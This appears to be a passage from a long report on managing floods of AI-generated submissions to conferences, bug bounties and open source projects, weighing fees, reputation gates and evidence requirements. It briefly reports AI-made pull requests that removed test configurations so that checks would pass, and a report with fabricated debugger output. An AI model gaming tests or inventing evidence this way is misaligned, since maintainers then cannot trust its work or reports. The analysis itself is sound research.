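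The conference accepted 858 of 6,342 submissions, or 13.5%, according to *IJCAI 2026* (2026), a series of daily reports by the German Informatics Society (GI), which sponsored the event. The programme chair, Diego Calvanese, said the conference had maintained a quality-driven review process because it limited the number of submissions, partly through the fee policy. He also credited the reviewers.

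We can't tell from his view how much the fee contributed, because the conference also limited each author to eight submissions, according to IJCAI's *Important Dates*, and has not separated the two effects. It would help to know how many papers authors abandoned between the submission deadline on 19 January and the payment deadline a week later, and how the share of authors with several papers has changed since 2025.

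The fee was also small beside the other costs of publishing there. At least one author of each accepted paper had to attend, and early registration alone cost $980 to $1,030 at IJCAI's regular rates. If an acceptance is worth $5,000 to a researcher, a $100 fee raises the minimum chance of acceptance that justifies submitting by only two percentage points.

For some authors, $100 is a lot of money. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a message to a mailing list for programming-language researchers, Tiwari (2026) suggested that a fee like IJCAI's could deter people from submitting entirely AI-generated papers, and that the amount should differ between developed and developing countries. Varying the fee would be fairer, but it would give authors a reason to submit through a colleague in a country where the fee is lower.

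### What other fees have done

Economics and finance journals have charged submission fees for decades. Economists have mostly studied these fees in theory, as Christopher Cotton did in *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (2013). Derek Leslie argued in *Are Delays in Academic Publishing Necessary?* (2005) that slow decisions can discourage submissions with little chance of acceptance in much the same way as a fee. The effect of fees is hard to measure by comparing journals that charge them with journals that don't, because the two groups also differ in prestige and rejection rate.

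Patent fees provide more direct evidence. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the 15th and each page after the 35th. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research finding that after the office raised its claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. At offices that charge for claims but effectively not for length, specifications have been getting longer for two decades.

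So applicants respond to fees by reducing whatever the office charges for. A conference that charges per paper might get fewer, longer papers, and a bounty programme that charges per report might get fewer reports with ten findings in each. Either fee could still save some review time, because a reviewer would learn the background only once.

### Deposits on bug reports

Sherlock runs bug bounties for blockchain software and takes a deposit from people who report flaws. Under its rules, a researcher gets no reward and loses the deposit if the bug is already public or was reported in an earlier audit, even if the report is accurate. This gives people a reason to search for earlier reports, which would help a team that keeps receiving the same accurate finding.

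Sherlock's rules also deal with self-interested judges. A customer may dismiss a report as a known or duplicate issue only with clear evidence of where the information was public before the report arrived. Both sides must accept the result of Sherlock's dispute process. Sherlock is not entirely neutral, since the customers are its clients, but it also needs researchers to keep reporting.

Sherlock ran contests in which many researchers examined the same code. *Potential judging setup*, an early note on how to judge them, raised the possibility of charging each competitor a deposit of 20 USDC (digital tokens worth about $20 in total) "so people have something to lose". By October 2026, Sherlock's documentation listed the contests as deprecated and replaced by a programme called Audit Engine, while bounties continued. The documentation does not link the change to deposits, and Sherlock does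 not appear to have published figures on whether deposits improve reports.

A flat $20 deposit could do little against large rewards. With $50,000 at stake, it raises the minimum chance of success that makes a $1 guess worth submitting from 0.002% to 0.04%. Matching the 9.3% threshold would take a deposit of about $5,100, which many skilled researchers could not afford.

Blockchain programmes can collect payments more easily because their researchers already hold digital money, which crosses borders easily, and a sender can't reverse a payment through a card company. Most open source projects have no similar way to collect payments, which was a large part of curl's case against charging.

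When Stenberg ended curl's bounty, he gave three reasons on daniel.haxx.se for not charging people to report flaws. Taking money from people in many countries is complicated and needs constant upkeep; refunds, disputed card payments and complaints would add work; and a charge would put off some people who had found real problems. He had considered a refundable fee in mid-2025 and thought it would slow bad reports significantly, but it seemed "rather hostile" for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for charging one at the time.

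In a message to curl's mailing list in August 2025, Stenberg (2025) proposed dropping the bug bounty first and considering a contract or deposit only if that failed. He suspected that it would fail, but AI slop had practically disappeared by spring 2026.

A bounty platform could take over the payments and refunds, which would answer the first two objections. The third would remain, and the reports of 2026 made it stronger. If curl had returned deposits only for confirmed vulnerabilities, about 84% of senders would have lost their money at that year's rates, roughly half of them after reporting a real bug that wasn't a security flaw. Returning deposits for any real bug would have been fairer, but then most senders would have got their money back and the team would have had almost as much to read.

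### Paying with reviews

A conference needs reviewing hours more than money. Under "reciprocal reviewing", it requires people who submit papers to review other people's. IJCAI added all authors to its pool of potential reviewers, except those already serving and those with too little experience, such as undergraduates and junior graduate students.

Reciprocal reviewing has an advantage over fees and deposits because it increases the supply of review time as submissions grow. If a paper needs four reviews of two hours each, its authors together owe eight hours of reviewing. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $240, which is more than IJCAI's fee. Researchers in poor countries also have as many hours to give as those in rich countries.

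Newcomers often can't review in exchange for submitting their papers, since venues don't want reviews from people who can't yet judge the work. At ICLR 2026, reviewers had to supply about 15,600 reviews for papers with no author on the programme committee, a little under one per reviewer.

A venue can combine the two kinds of payment by using fees to reward reviewers. IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* set out three levels of discount on registration:

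| Level | Main requirement | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Every stage done on time, plus extra reviews | 100% |
| Silver | At least five reviews on time, or three or more emergency reviews | 50% |
| Bronze | Three or four reviews on time, or one or two emergency reviews | 25% |

At the early non-member price of $1,030, a reviewer who earned the silver discount with five reviews saved $515, or $103 per review. A single emergency review could save a reviewer about $258. Every paper gets at least two reviews, so a $100 fee provides at most $50 for each, and primary papers contribute nothing. The discount is not transferable, so reviewers who don't attend get nothing. The fees could therefore cover the discounts only if many reviewers failed to qualify or did not attend.

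Under the rules, a review counts as good enough unless someone raises serious concerns about it. This keeps the scheme cheap to run, but it rewards reviewers more reliably for being on time than for being careful.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, propose a full currency. Researchers would earn "review credits" for good reviews and spend them on submissions. Each month the venue would adjust the price of a submission by a simple rule:

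next price = current price + γ × (submissions − review capacity)

Unlike a fixed fee, this price rises with demand. The parameter γ sets how fast the price reacts, and the venue sets a minimum and a maximum. If γ is 0.001 and submissions exceed capacity by 1,000, the price rises by one credit. First-time authors would start with some free credits, and credits would expire so that nobody could hoard them.

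The credits would also be transferable, so a rich laboratory could presumably buy them from people who need money, which would partly turn the scheme into a fee. Free starting credits reward people for creating new identities, so Farooq and Iqbal want institutions to verify who people are. Groups of friends could trade favourable reviews. The venue would also have to measure review quality, and one proposed measure, authors' ratings of the reviews they receive, may favour kind reviewers over accurate ones.

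No evidence supports any of this yet. Farooq and Iqbal describe their ideas as starting points that need simulation before use. They plan to simulate a conference first, then run a randomised trial at a software engineering workshop in 2026 or 2027.

### Reviews written by AI

A duty to review takes up an author's time only if a person does the reviewing. An author who lets an AI system write the four reviews owed for a paper spends a few minutes instead of eight hours. The conference still receives its reviews, and the organizers may not notice that they contain little human judgment.

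This seems to have happened on a large scale at ICLR 2026. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became suspicious of wordy reviews that asked for unusual statistical analyses, and offered a reward to anyone who could scan the conference for AI text. According to Slashdot, the detection company Pangram Labs responded by screening 75,800 reviews, and classed 21% of them, about 15,900, as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some sign of AI use, though ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI to polish text.

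Pangram's detector is a classifier, a program trained on many samples of human and AI writing to recognize the patterns typical of each. It can estimate how much of a review's text came from a model, but not whether the reviewer read the paper. One reviewer might paste the paper into a model and copy out the reply, while another reads it closely, writes rough notes in Chinese and has a model turn them into an English review. The detector might class both reviews as fully AI-generated, although only the first reviewer avoided the work.

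Even if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the other reviews, the true share would still be about 17%. Pangram sells detection and gained publicity from the result, so an independent check would help. ICLR's reviews are public, so anyone with access to the detector could run it on reviews from before late 2022. Hardly anyone had a tool that could write a review then, so nearly all its flags would be mistakes.

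The figure also doesn't show that compulsory reviewing caused the problem. Volunteers can use AI too, especially when they have as much to read as ICLR's reviewers did. A comparison between authors who had to review and people who chose to would be better evidence.

Enforcing the duty requires greater accuracy than estimating a total. IJCAI's *Principles of Peer Review and Recognition* requires each reviewer to be the review's sole author and allows AI only to improve its quality and readability. At ICLR's scale, a detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of the other reviews would produce about 600 false accusations. If flagged reviewers had their own papers rejected, some careful people would lose their work because of how their reviews sounded. An area chair could instead ask the reviewer a question about the paper, but a reviewer who had used an agent for the review could also use it to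 answer.

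## Reputation gates: admitting submitters by their record

Caps and charges usually treat a stranger much like a contributor of ten years' standing. A reputation gate lets reviewers treat the two differently.

### Identity, reputation and vouching

An identity check establishes whether an account belongs to one real person. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, allows each user one account and may suspend anyone who misrepresents who they are, under its *Identity and Affiliation* policy. Identity checks make other rules enforceable, because a cap on submissions or a ban then applies to a person and not just to a login. They are almost no help in predicting the quality of that person's next paper.

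A submitter's reputation is a record of what they have done, and it predicts their next submission to the extent that people are consistent. A submitter with no record can be helped by someone who vouches for them. The vouch predicts only as much as the voucher knows about the submitter, and the voucher has little reason to be careful unless a mistake has consequences for them.

### Vouch

In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp and created the terminal program Ghostty, released a system called Vouch. He took the idea for it from the open source project Pi. He wrote that AI had removed the natural barrier that let open source projects trust people by default.

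A project adds Vouch's scripts to its GitHub repository, where they check who sent each new pull request. If nobody has vouched for the sender, they can close the pull request before anyone reads it. Only people with write access may vouch for someone, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. They vouch by commenting on an issue or running a command. Vouched contributors can't vouch for others, so one careless decision doesn't let in a chain of people. Maintainers can also block a user by "denouncing" them.

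Hashimoto made it easy to get vouched for in his own projects. A newcomer opens an issue, introduces themselves and describes what they would like to contribute, so the maintainer reads a paragraph before deciding whether to accept code from them. An agent can write that paragraph too, so the requirement only stops people who don't bother with it. Vouched contributors still can't merge anything themselves, and reviewers check their code as before.

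Each project keeps its list in a plain text file in its own repository. Hashimoto hopes that projects with similar values will eventually share their lists automatically, so that a vouch or a denouncement in one also counts in the others. Good contributors would not have to introduce themselves to each project, but mistakes would also spread. Suppose 50 projects share lists, and each has an independent 2% chance of vouching for a particular careless sender. If one vouch is enough for all of them, the sender has a 64% chance of getting into every project. Similarly, if one project denounced a newcomer over a quarrel, all 50 could shut that person out.

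Ghostty closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). It is unclear how many other projects use Vouch. The software directory ecosyste.ms showed that its repository had 3,024 stars eleven days after Hashimoto created it, but stars are roughly bookmarks and show interest rather than use. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by a developer called rosslazer, described a program that searches GitHub for these files and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next step was to let projects use this data to approve contributors automatically. A maintainer who vouched for someone after reading one paragraph may not have meant to recommend them to other projects on GitHub.

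There are no good data on how well reputation gates work. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about alternatives to pull requests and found that restricting who may contribute was the response projects had adopted most often. None of the measurements in those documents tested whether this or any other response improves review.

### HackerOne's scores and arXiv's endorsements

HackerOne scores people by how their reports turn out. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new profile starts with 100 points. A confirmed report adds 7 points, a report closed as not applicable subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10. A bounty adds 10 to 50 more, depending on how it compares with the programme's average. The total can't fall below zero, and HackerOne limits how many reports people with low totals can submit in a set period.

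A running total can hide poor accuracy behind a large number of reports, as HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* acknowledged when the company introduced a second score. "Signal" is the average number of points per report, without the bounty points, on a scale from −10 to 7. It leaves out duplicates and reports closed as merely informative. If a share v of someone's remaining reports is confirmed and the rest are closed as not applicable, their Signal is

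7v − 5(1 − v) = 12v − 5

A Signal of 1 therefore means that half of these reports were valid. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* gives the example of two researchers with 141 points each but Signals of 4.6 and 2.09. By this formula, about 80% of the first researcher's reports and 59% of the second's were valid. According to HackerOne's *Reducing Noise*, a programme can refuse reports from anyone below a minimum Signal. Node.js introduced such a requirement in 2026.

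arXiv relies on sponsors. Until January 2026, an email address at a recognised research institution was usually enough for a first paper. Since 21 January, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. The *Math Endorsement* rules allow an automatic endorsement only to someone who has both an institutional address and a paper on the site that a co-author submitted.

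Endorsing a paper on arXiv involves much less than peer review. The endorser should know the author or see the paper, and should check that the paper suits the subject, but arXiv doesn't expect them to verify the results. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the field, and only papers submitted between three months and five years ago count. The three-month wait presumably slows down anyone creating fake authors to endorse one another. arXiv keeps endorsements private, so an endorser who approves nonsense loses no standing among colleagues, though arXiv can take away their right to endorse.

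| | Vouch | HackerOne | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the sender | A maintainer of the project | Security teams, through their past verdicts | An established author in the field |
| What a newcomer needs | An introduction, in Hashimoto's projects | Nothing, unless the programme sets a minimum Signal | An endorsement |
| What damages a sender's standing | A denouncement | Invalid reports | Breaking arXiv's policies |

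Judging senders by their records makes sense only if past quality predicts future quality, a good record is hard to build, and people can't discard a bad one.

### Does past quality predict future quality?

Suppose one sender in five is careful, and 80% of their reports are valid, while only 5% of everyone else's are. A report from a stranger then has a 20% chance of being valid. The chance for their next report rises to 65% if the first was valid and falls to about 9% if it was invalid. A single past result is very informative when senders differ this much and don't change over time.

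AI weakens both conditions. If most senders give the same model the same short request, their reports will be about equally good, and it will be hard to tell from their records who is careful. A change in tools can also change people's results without anyone becoming more careful, as probably happened at curl in spring 2026.

Maintainers already use submitters' records informally. Among the slop pull requests studied by Raskin and colleagues, maintainers cited the author's profile as a reason for flagging or closing 82, and bots did so for another 12. These counts don't show whether the maintainers were right. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers gave more weight to a contributor's behavior in the current review than to their profile.

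HackerOne has kept reputation scores for over a decade. When it introduced them, an average of 19% of reports on its platform were valid, according to HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*. curl took its reports through HackerOne in 2025, and its share of valid reports still fell to about 5%. So keeping scores is not enough to prevent a flood of invalid reports, at least when a programme gets many reports from people with short records.

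### Is a good record costly to build?

Neil (2026), an open source maintainer, writes in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that contributions to open source are "a kind of currency" with employers. He describes how someone can ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and open pull requests to fix them, without ever using the software. He suspects that a substantial share of recent contributions came about this way, though he calls this the cynical part of him speaking. If projects admitted people by their number of merged pull requests, submitters would have one more reason to collect them, and maintainers would have to review the pull requests that build each submitter's record.

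Records take the least effort to acquire where anyone can write them. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on blockchains, where AI agents can register an identity and collect ratings from clients. The registries are meant to help agents decide whether to deal with unfamiliar agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected the records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

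They asked how many fake top ratings would lift an agent's average to 90 out of 100, a level at which a client might trust it. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number needed is

k = n(90 − m)/(100 − 90), rounded up

An agent with four ratings that average 88 needs only one fake rating to raise its average to at least 90. The median agent on each of the blockchains also needed only one, which cost between $0.0027 and $0.055. An agent with 100 ratings that average 70 would need 200, which would cost about 54 cents on the cheapest blockchain. These figures assume a maximum rating of 100, but the registries allowed far larger values, so a single fake rating could outweigh all of an agent's honest ones.

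At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came without evidence that the rater had paid the agent or given it a task. Xiong and colleagues also flagged between 59% and 91% of raters, depending on the blockchain, as likely Sybil accounts because they had first received money from the same source as other raters. This is not proof, since unrelated people can share a source. There was also little to steal so far. On Base, one of the three blockchains, the median agent in the study's payment data had received 70 cents.

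HackerOne's points are much harder to fake because a security team has to confirm each report. The same is true of merged pull requests as long as maintainers check them properly. A reputation gate therefore depends on how reliably reviewers judged each submitter's past work.

### Can people discard a bad record?

Stenberg tried banning people who sent curl AI-generated reports, but this didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day (Brockmeier 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*, reporting on a conference talk). HackerOne's points have the same weakness. A new profile starts at 100 points and drops to zero after twenty reports are closed as not applicable, but the submitter can then open another account and start at 100 again. The identity checks that HackerOne now requires for paying programmes make it harder to open new accounts this way.

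Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick pointed out in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that if new names are free, nobody will keep a name whose record is worse than having no record. A bad record therefore deters people only if a system treats newcomers about as badly as known offenders. In their model, newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have earned trust, and no other arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation while names remain free. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, which is the social cost in the title. Friedman and Resnick suggested charging for new names, or having a trusted body issue each person one anonymous name that they can't replace.

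John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can practically always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal and well coordinated everyone's computing resources are. A university or passport office can act as that authority, but many open source contributors use names that no one has checked.

Even if nobody could evade bans, they would come too late to stop most slop, because most of the people in Raskin and colleagues' data sent only one labelled pull request.

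A system can limit the damage from false accounts without identifying them. Suppose each person extends a limited amount of trust to people they know, and an attacker has persuaded two honest people to extend 10 units each. The attacker can create a thousand accounts that all trust one another, but together they can draw on only those 20 units. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses this principle to limit how much money AI agents can lose to dishonest sellers, and the limit held in tests with up to 10,000 false identities. An earlier system, Ostra, used it against unwanted messages. A project could apply it to reviews by letting each trusted contributor sponsor two strangers' pull requests a month, so that accounts without a sponsor would get no reviews, however many an attacker created.

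### Earning trust in order to abuse it

Some attackers build a real record before they attack. From 2021, an account called Jia Tan sent useful changes to xz, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Other accounts pressed its overworked volunteer maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan became a maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a hidden way into affected computers. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it that March while investigating slow logins, before most systems had installed those versions.

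Any gate based on past contributions would have admitted Jia Tan, the contributor who put a backdoor in xz. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) draws the same lesson from xz and from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through shared software packages. In both cases, the malicious releases came from accounts that people already trusted. He argues that limits on outsiders reduce the volume of submissions but don't solve the problem of trust.

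This objection is weaker than it may seem when the goal is to protect review attention, because hardly anyone would do two years of useful work for the chance to send slop. But it is a strong reason to give people with good records quicker but equally careful reviews. AI may also make such patience easier, since one person's agents could send useful changes to hundreds of projects for years and wait for any of them to offer more access.

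### What newcomers lose

A gate that requires a record shuts out newcomers who have done nothing wrong. It may shut them out permanently, because they can't build a record without submitting something.

Many newcomers' submissions are good. In the data from Afroz and colleagues, maintainers merged roughly 40% of pull requests from one-time contributors in 2025. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) found that the merge rate for people new to a project declined over four years but was still around half in the last year. If 40% of newcomers' pull requests are good and each takes an hour to review, a project that refuses them all loses one good change for every 2.5 hours it saves. If only 5% are good, it saves 20 hours for each good change lost. Many projects would therefore lose too much good work by refusing all newcomers, though doing so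 may make sense for the few that receive most of the slop.

This calculation leaves out what newcomers do later. Nearly every maintainer was once a newcomer, and project owners have often chosen new maintainers by watching what people contributed. Treude and Baltes warn that restrictions may reduce this visible activity and the learning that happens during code review. A project that saves time this year could therefore have fewer reviewers in five years. Nobody yet knows how large these effects are, so Treude and Baltes plan to compare projects that restricted pull requests with similar projects that did not.

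Vouching also favours people with connections. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor to endorse a first paper on arXiv, while an independent researcher may have to write to strangers. In an *Open Letter* (2026), one such researcher described asking arXiv for an accommodation because of a disability and being told "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives one side of a dispute, but the disadvantage it describes follows directly from the rule. It proposed a provisional route, with arXiv itself reviewing these papers. That would be fairer, but arXiv would have to spend more of the review time that endorsement is meant to save.

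A small open quota would still let people without sponsors submit. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) reports that Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through software systems, introduced limits on pull requests from new contributors. ICLR's allowance of one paper without a qualified reviewer is similar. If a project sets aside five reviews a month for strangers and assigns them by lottery, a flood of submissions can't overwhelm its reviewers, but it can crowd out genuine newcomers. Ten genuine newcomers would each have a 50% chance of a review, but adding 90 false accounts would cut that chance to 5%.

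Requiring a sponsor for first submissions protects better against false accounts, but sponsors then have to do some of the reading. At least one arXiv endorser asks for the full draft and runs it through an AI reviewer before deciding. Limiting the number of sponsorships would also give sponsors a reason to be careful, because sponsoring a careless stranger would use up a place that could have gone to a good one.

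Records that expire give a fresh start to people who have improved. HackerOne uses only the last 365 days of someone's Signal when it checks whether they meet a programme's minimum. Expiry also makes an old, trusted account less valuable to someone who steals or buys it. But it penalises occasional contributors. A researcher who finds one serious flaw every two years would never have a current record, and HackerOne doesn't calculate Signal until someone has more than three closed reports.

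### Whose reputation is at stake when an agent submits?

When an AI agent sends a pull request, a project could hold the result against the agent, the person who runs it or the company that made its model.

An agent's own record is the easiest to escape. Its operator can give it a new name, or keep the name and change the model behind it overnight. In the ERC-8004 registries, agent identities are tokens that owners can transfer, so someone can buy an agent along with its good rating. A single Ethereum transaction registered 182 agents. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each "principal", the party behind the accounts, instead of each individual address.

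The operator's record is a better basis for admission because the operator chooses the model, decides how much to check and can learn from a rejection. arXiv already holds each author fully responsible for a paper, however its contents were generated, as a member of its moderation team explained in TechSpot. Authors who submit unchecked language model output risk a one-year suspension, though only on what arXiv's scientific director called "incontrovertible evidence", according to CERN Courier (2026). LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building programming languages, bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, so a person is responsible for each action.

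A record for each model could help reviewers estimate the average quality of its output, but careful and careless people use the same models. It would also require senders to name the model truthfully. Stenberg said in his talk that when curl asked reporters to declare AI use, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. In Raskin and colleagues' study, only about 14% of the slop pull requests disclosed AI use from the start. A model maker's reputation is most clearly at stake when the company submits work itself, as Anthropic did with its 45 findings for curl, because it is then also the operator.

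## Requiring evidence before a person reads

Reviewers who know nothing about a sender can still require evidence about the submission before they begin a full review. The evidence may be something a machine can check, such as a script that triggers a security flaw, or something that shows a person understands the work, such as a correct answer to a question about it.

A newcomer can meet an evidence requirement with a first submission, but may not yet have the record that a reputation gate requires. AI triage uses software to predict a submission's quality. A sender can do little about an unfavourable prediction, but someone whose script fails to run knows what to fix.

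The time saved depends on how often valid and worthless submissions meet the requirement. If v is the valid rate, s the share of valid submissions that pass and f the share of worthless ones that pass, the valid rate among those that reach a reviewer is

vs/(vs + (1 − v)f)

Suppose the security team with 20 hours a week receives 20 reports a week, of which three are real. It requires each report to include a working demonstration, which software runs automatically. If 90% of the real reports and 10% of the worthless ones pass, an average of 4.4 reports a week reach a person, and 61% of them are real. Checking them takes 8.8 hours instead of the 40 needed for all 20, and the team loses about one real finding every three weeks. If AI can fake the evidence so well that 90% of the worthless reports also pass, 18 reports get through and the share that are real stays at 15%.

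If all 20 reports were real, 18 would pass and take 36 hours to check, so the team would still be overloaded.

### How far each kind of evidence can be trusted

The table starts with the evidence that a reviewer can trust most before reading the submission.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The theorem follows from its assumptions | Whether the theorem means what the author claims, and whether it matters |
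| Demonstration that the recipient has run | The behaviour is real | Whether it is a security flaw, and how serious |
| Automated tests | The change breaks nothing that the tests cover | Whether the change is right in other respects, and wanted |
| Declaration of AI use | A "yes" is probably true | The quality of the work |
| Written rationale | Almost nothing until someone reads it | Whether the reasons are sound and the sender understands them |

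For a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language and a program verifies each one. Such a proof can show, for example, that a function never reads outside its own memory, but it can't show that a paper is significant.

A demonstration is good evidence only once the recipient has run it. In May 2025, curl received a report of a flaw in its handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included a supposed demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. Brockmeier reports that the function named in the report did not exist in curl and that the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

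AI agents now write good demonstrations, so a demonstration no longer shows that a person made an effort. It still shows that the reported behaviour is real, because the software misbehaves in the same way whoever wrote the script, but it doesn't show how much the behaviour matters. For example, Anthropic's November findings for curl came with ways to reproduce them, but few were vulnerabilities.

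Requiring a demonstration can also cause false rejections. Some flaws appear only on unusual hardware or when two events happen almost simultaneously, and a user who has seen a crash may be unable to reproduce it.

### Code has tests, but bug reports often don't

A code change to curl must pass about 200 automated jobs before anyone looks at it. Vulnerability reports had no such test, so someone on the security team had to work out whether each claim was true. This may help explain why slop overwhelmed the security team in 2025 while pull requests remained manageable. But curl paid for vulnerabilities and not for pull requests, which could also explain the difference. The tests also did not prevent the rise in doubtful AI-made pull requests in autumn 2026.

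In *You can contribute if you... An Empirical Framework of AI Contribution Policies*, Robles and German (2026) examined 209 open source projects and found that projects that permit AI-written code are often strictest about AI-written bug reports. NumPy, SciPy and Matplotlib, for example, accept code written with AI if the contributor discloses it, but prohibit AI-written descriptions of bugs. Robles and German explain that tests can separate correct code from incorrect code, while an invented bug looks like a real one until someone tries to reproduce it.

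Where a bug can be reproduced, asking for a script that reproduces it addresses this problem more directly than banning AI-written descriptions. A ban excludes real bugs if a model described them, and it still admits imaginary bugs described by people.

Tests are reliable only if the sender can't change them. Raskin and colleagues found slop pull requests that edited a project's automated workflow or removed its test configuration so the checks would pass. A project can guard against this by running its own copy of the tests and having a person review any change to the test setup.

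Some projects ask for evidence that the contributor has tried the change. In the same dataset, maintainers cited insufficient verification as a reason for flagging or closing 67 pull requests, and bots did so for another ten. One project's bot closes pull requests that lack proof of testing, and sometimes invites the sender to add a screenshot or video. Asking for a link to an existing bug report or request is a weaker safeguard, because two-thirds of the slop pull requests already included one. It would have stopped a third at most.

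### Reviewability

Even a correct change can waste a reviewer's time. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues define "reviewability" as how far a pull request provides the context, evidence, limited scope and accountable human involvement that reviewers need to use their time well. A correct 2,000-line change with no explanation may be much harder to review than an unfinished 50-line change whose author explains what it does and which part they are unsure about.

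In a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they believed AI had largely written. The three most common requirements for such pull requests before a detailed review were passing tests (67%), a clear description (57%), and evidence that a known person would maintain the code (42%). Only 19% said they applied the same criteria no matter who or what had written the code.

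Respondents often wanted more explanation of a change even when it had passed its tests. For refactoring, which is meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 52% were likely to accept a person's change without more explanation, and 20% an AI's. For documentation, 85% were likely to accept a person's change and 67% an AI's. It makes sense that the gap was larger for refactoring, because tests may miss a subtle change in behaviour, while a reviewer can usually judge documentation by reading it.

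Respondents also suggested matching the evidence to the change. Someone changing a database might supply a plan for undoing the change, and someone claiming a speed improvement might supply measurements. Matching evidence this way is more useful than a general demand for tests, though maintainers have to decide in advance what evidence to require for each kind of change.

If they suspected a newcomer of sending AI-written work without much thought, 56% of respondents would ask the newcomer to show, before review, that they understood the change, and 38% would want them to discuss the issue before submitting code. Only 13% would close pull requests that looked like unmodified AI output. For 81% of respondents, evidence of testing counted heavily in a newcomer's favour.

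These requirements still let newcomers contribute, but they take up some of the time they are meant to protect, because someone has to ask the question and read the answer. An agent can also write a convincing answer. It would make sense to run the automatic checks first and question only the people whose work passes.

The survey records what people say they do, which may be kinder or more orderly than what they actually do. Participants volunteered, and many came from mature open source projects. The question about AI-written changes always followed the one about human-written changes and put more emphasis on human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps between the answers as upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone. Most of the percentages come from lists of options, and people may choose options they would not have thought of themselves.

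### What projects' policies require

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for rules on AI use in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that met their activity criteria and found policies in 118. Of these, 78% allowed AI help, 51% required contributors to disclose it, and 74% required human involvement, which generally meant that a person had to review and understand the work. The disclosure figure is somewhat too high because it includes Electron, a tool for building desktop applications, whose policy only encourages disclosure.

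A larger study had similar results. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies from the 2,000 most popular repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. About 83% permitted or encouraged AI in code, 49% required disclosure and 67% required a high level of human involvement. The two studies used different samples and categories, so the higher share of permissive policies may not mean that projects have become more welcoming.

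Written policies seem harsher than the survey answers. Hora and colleagues found 188 measures against slop in the policies, and almost half consisted of closing pull requests with little or no review. Projects under heavy pressure may be more likely to write such rules down, or reviewers may describe themselves as more patient than they are.

Robles and German classed 34 projects as regulating AI use, rather than prohibiting or simply permitting it, and found that all 34 require contributors to understand their work. This rule is especially hard to enforce because no automated test can check it. In practice, it mostly gives maintainers a reason to stop reviewing when someone can't explain a change.

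Some projects have moved towards requiring evidence that is easier to check. Hora and colleagues read the notes maintainers wrote when they revised their AI policies. Maintainers described one revision as "gate contributions on evidence, not permission", and in another they required proof that AI-assisted changes worked. Only 31 of the notes clearly explained a revision, so these two examples don't establish a trend.

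### Do people disclose AI use?

In May 2025, curl began asking everyone who reported a vulnerability whether they had used AI to find it or write the report. Stenberg's announcement, quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2025), warned that anyone who said yes could expect a stream of questions to test their intelligence. It also said he would instantly ban anyone whose report the team judged to be slop. Reporters soon stopped saying that they had used AI.

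Disclosure was also uncommon in the slop pull requests. Raskin and colleagues found that 14% disclosed AI use from the start and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. These figures don't measure compliance, because some projects may not have required disclosure and some authors may not have used AI. The dataset also leaves out AI-assisted work that maintainers liked, whose authors may have disclosed AI use more often.

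Journals have had even less success. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. Yet only 76 (about 0.1%) of the 75,000 papers they examined from 2023 onwards disclosed AI use. According to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), the rate has risen since early 2023, but only from about 0.01% to 0.43%.

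Disclosure is much more common at computer science conferences, even without strict enforcement. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosure statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR and 40% of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. But authors lose little by admitting that a model polished their English, and many of the statements may give a reviewer little useful information. Almost half of those at ICLR listed tasks for which the authors had *not* used AI, and one detailed statement appeared in several unrelated papers.

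### Why punishing admission fails

A sender who has used AI gains by admitting it only if

A < qB

Here A is the time it takes to admit AI use, q is the chance that the project catches someone who hides it, and B is the time lost by getting caught. Suppose answering curl's questions takes two hours, while a banned reporter can open a new account in ten minutes. Hiding AI use then saves time even for someone who is certain to get caught.

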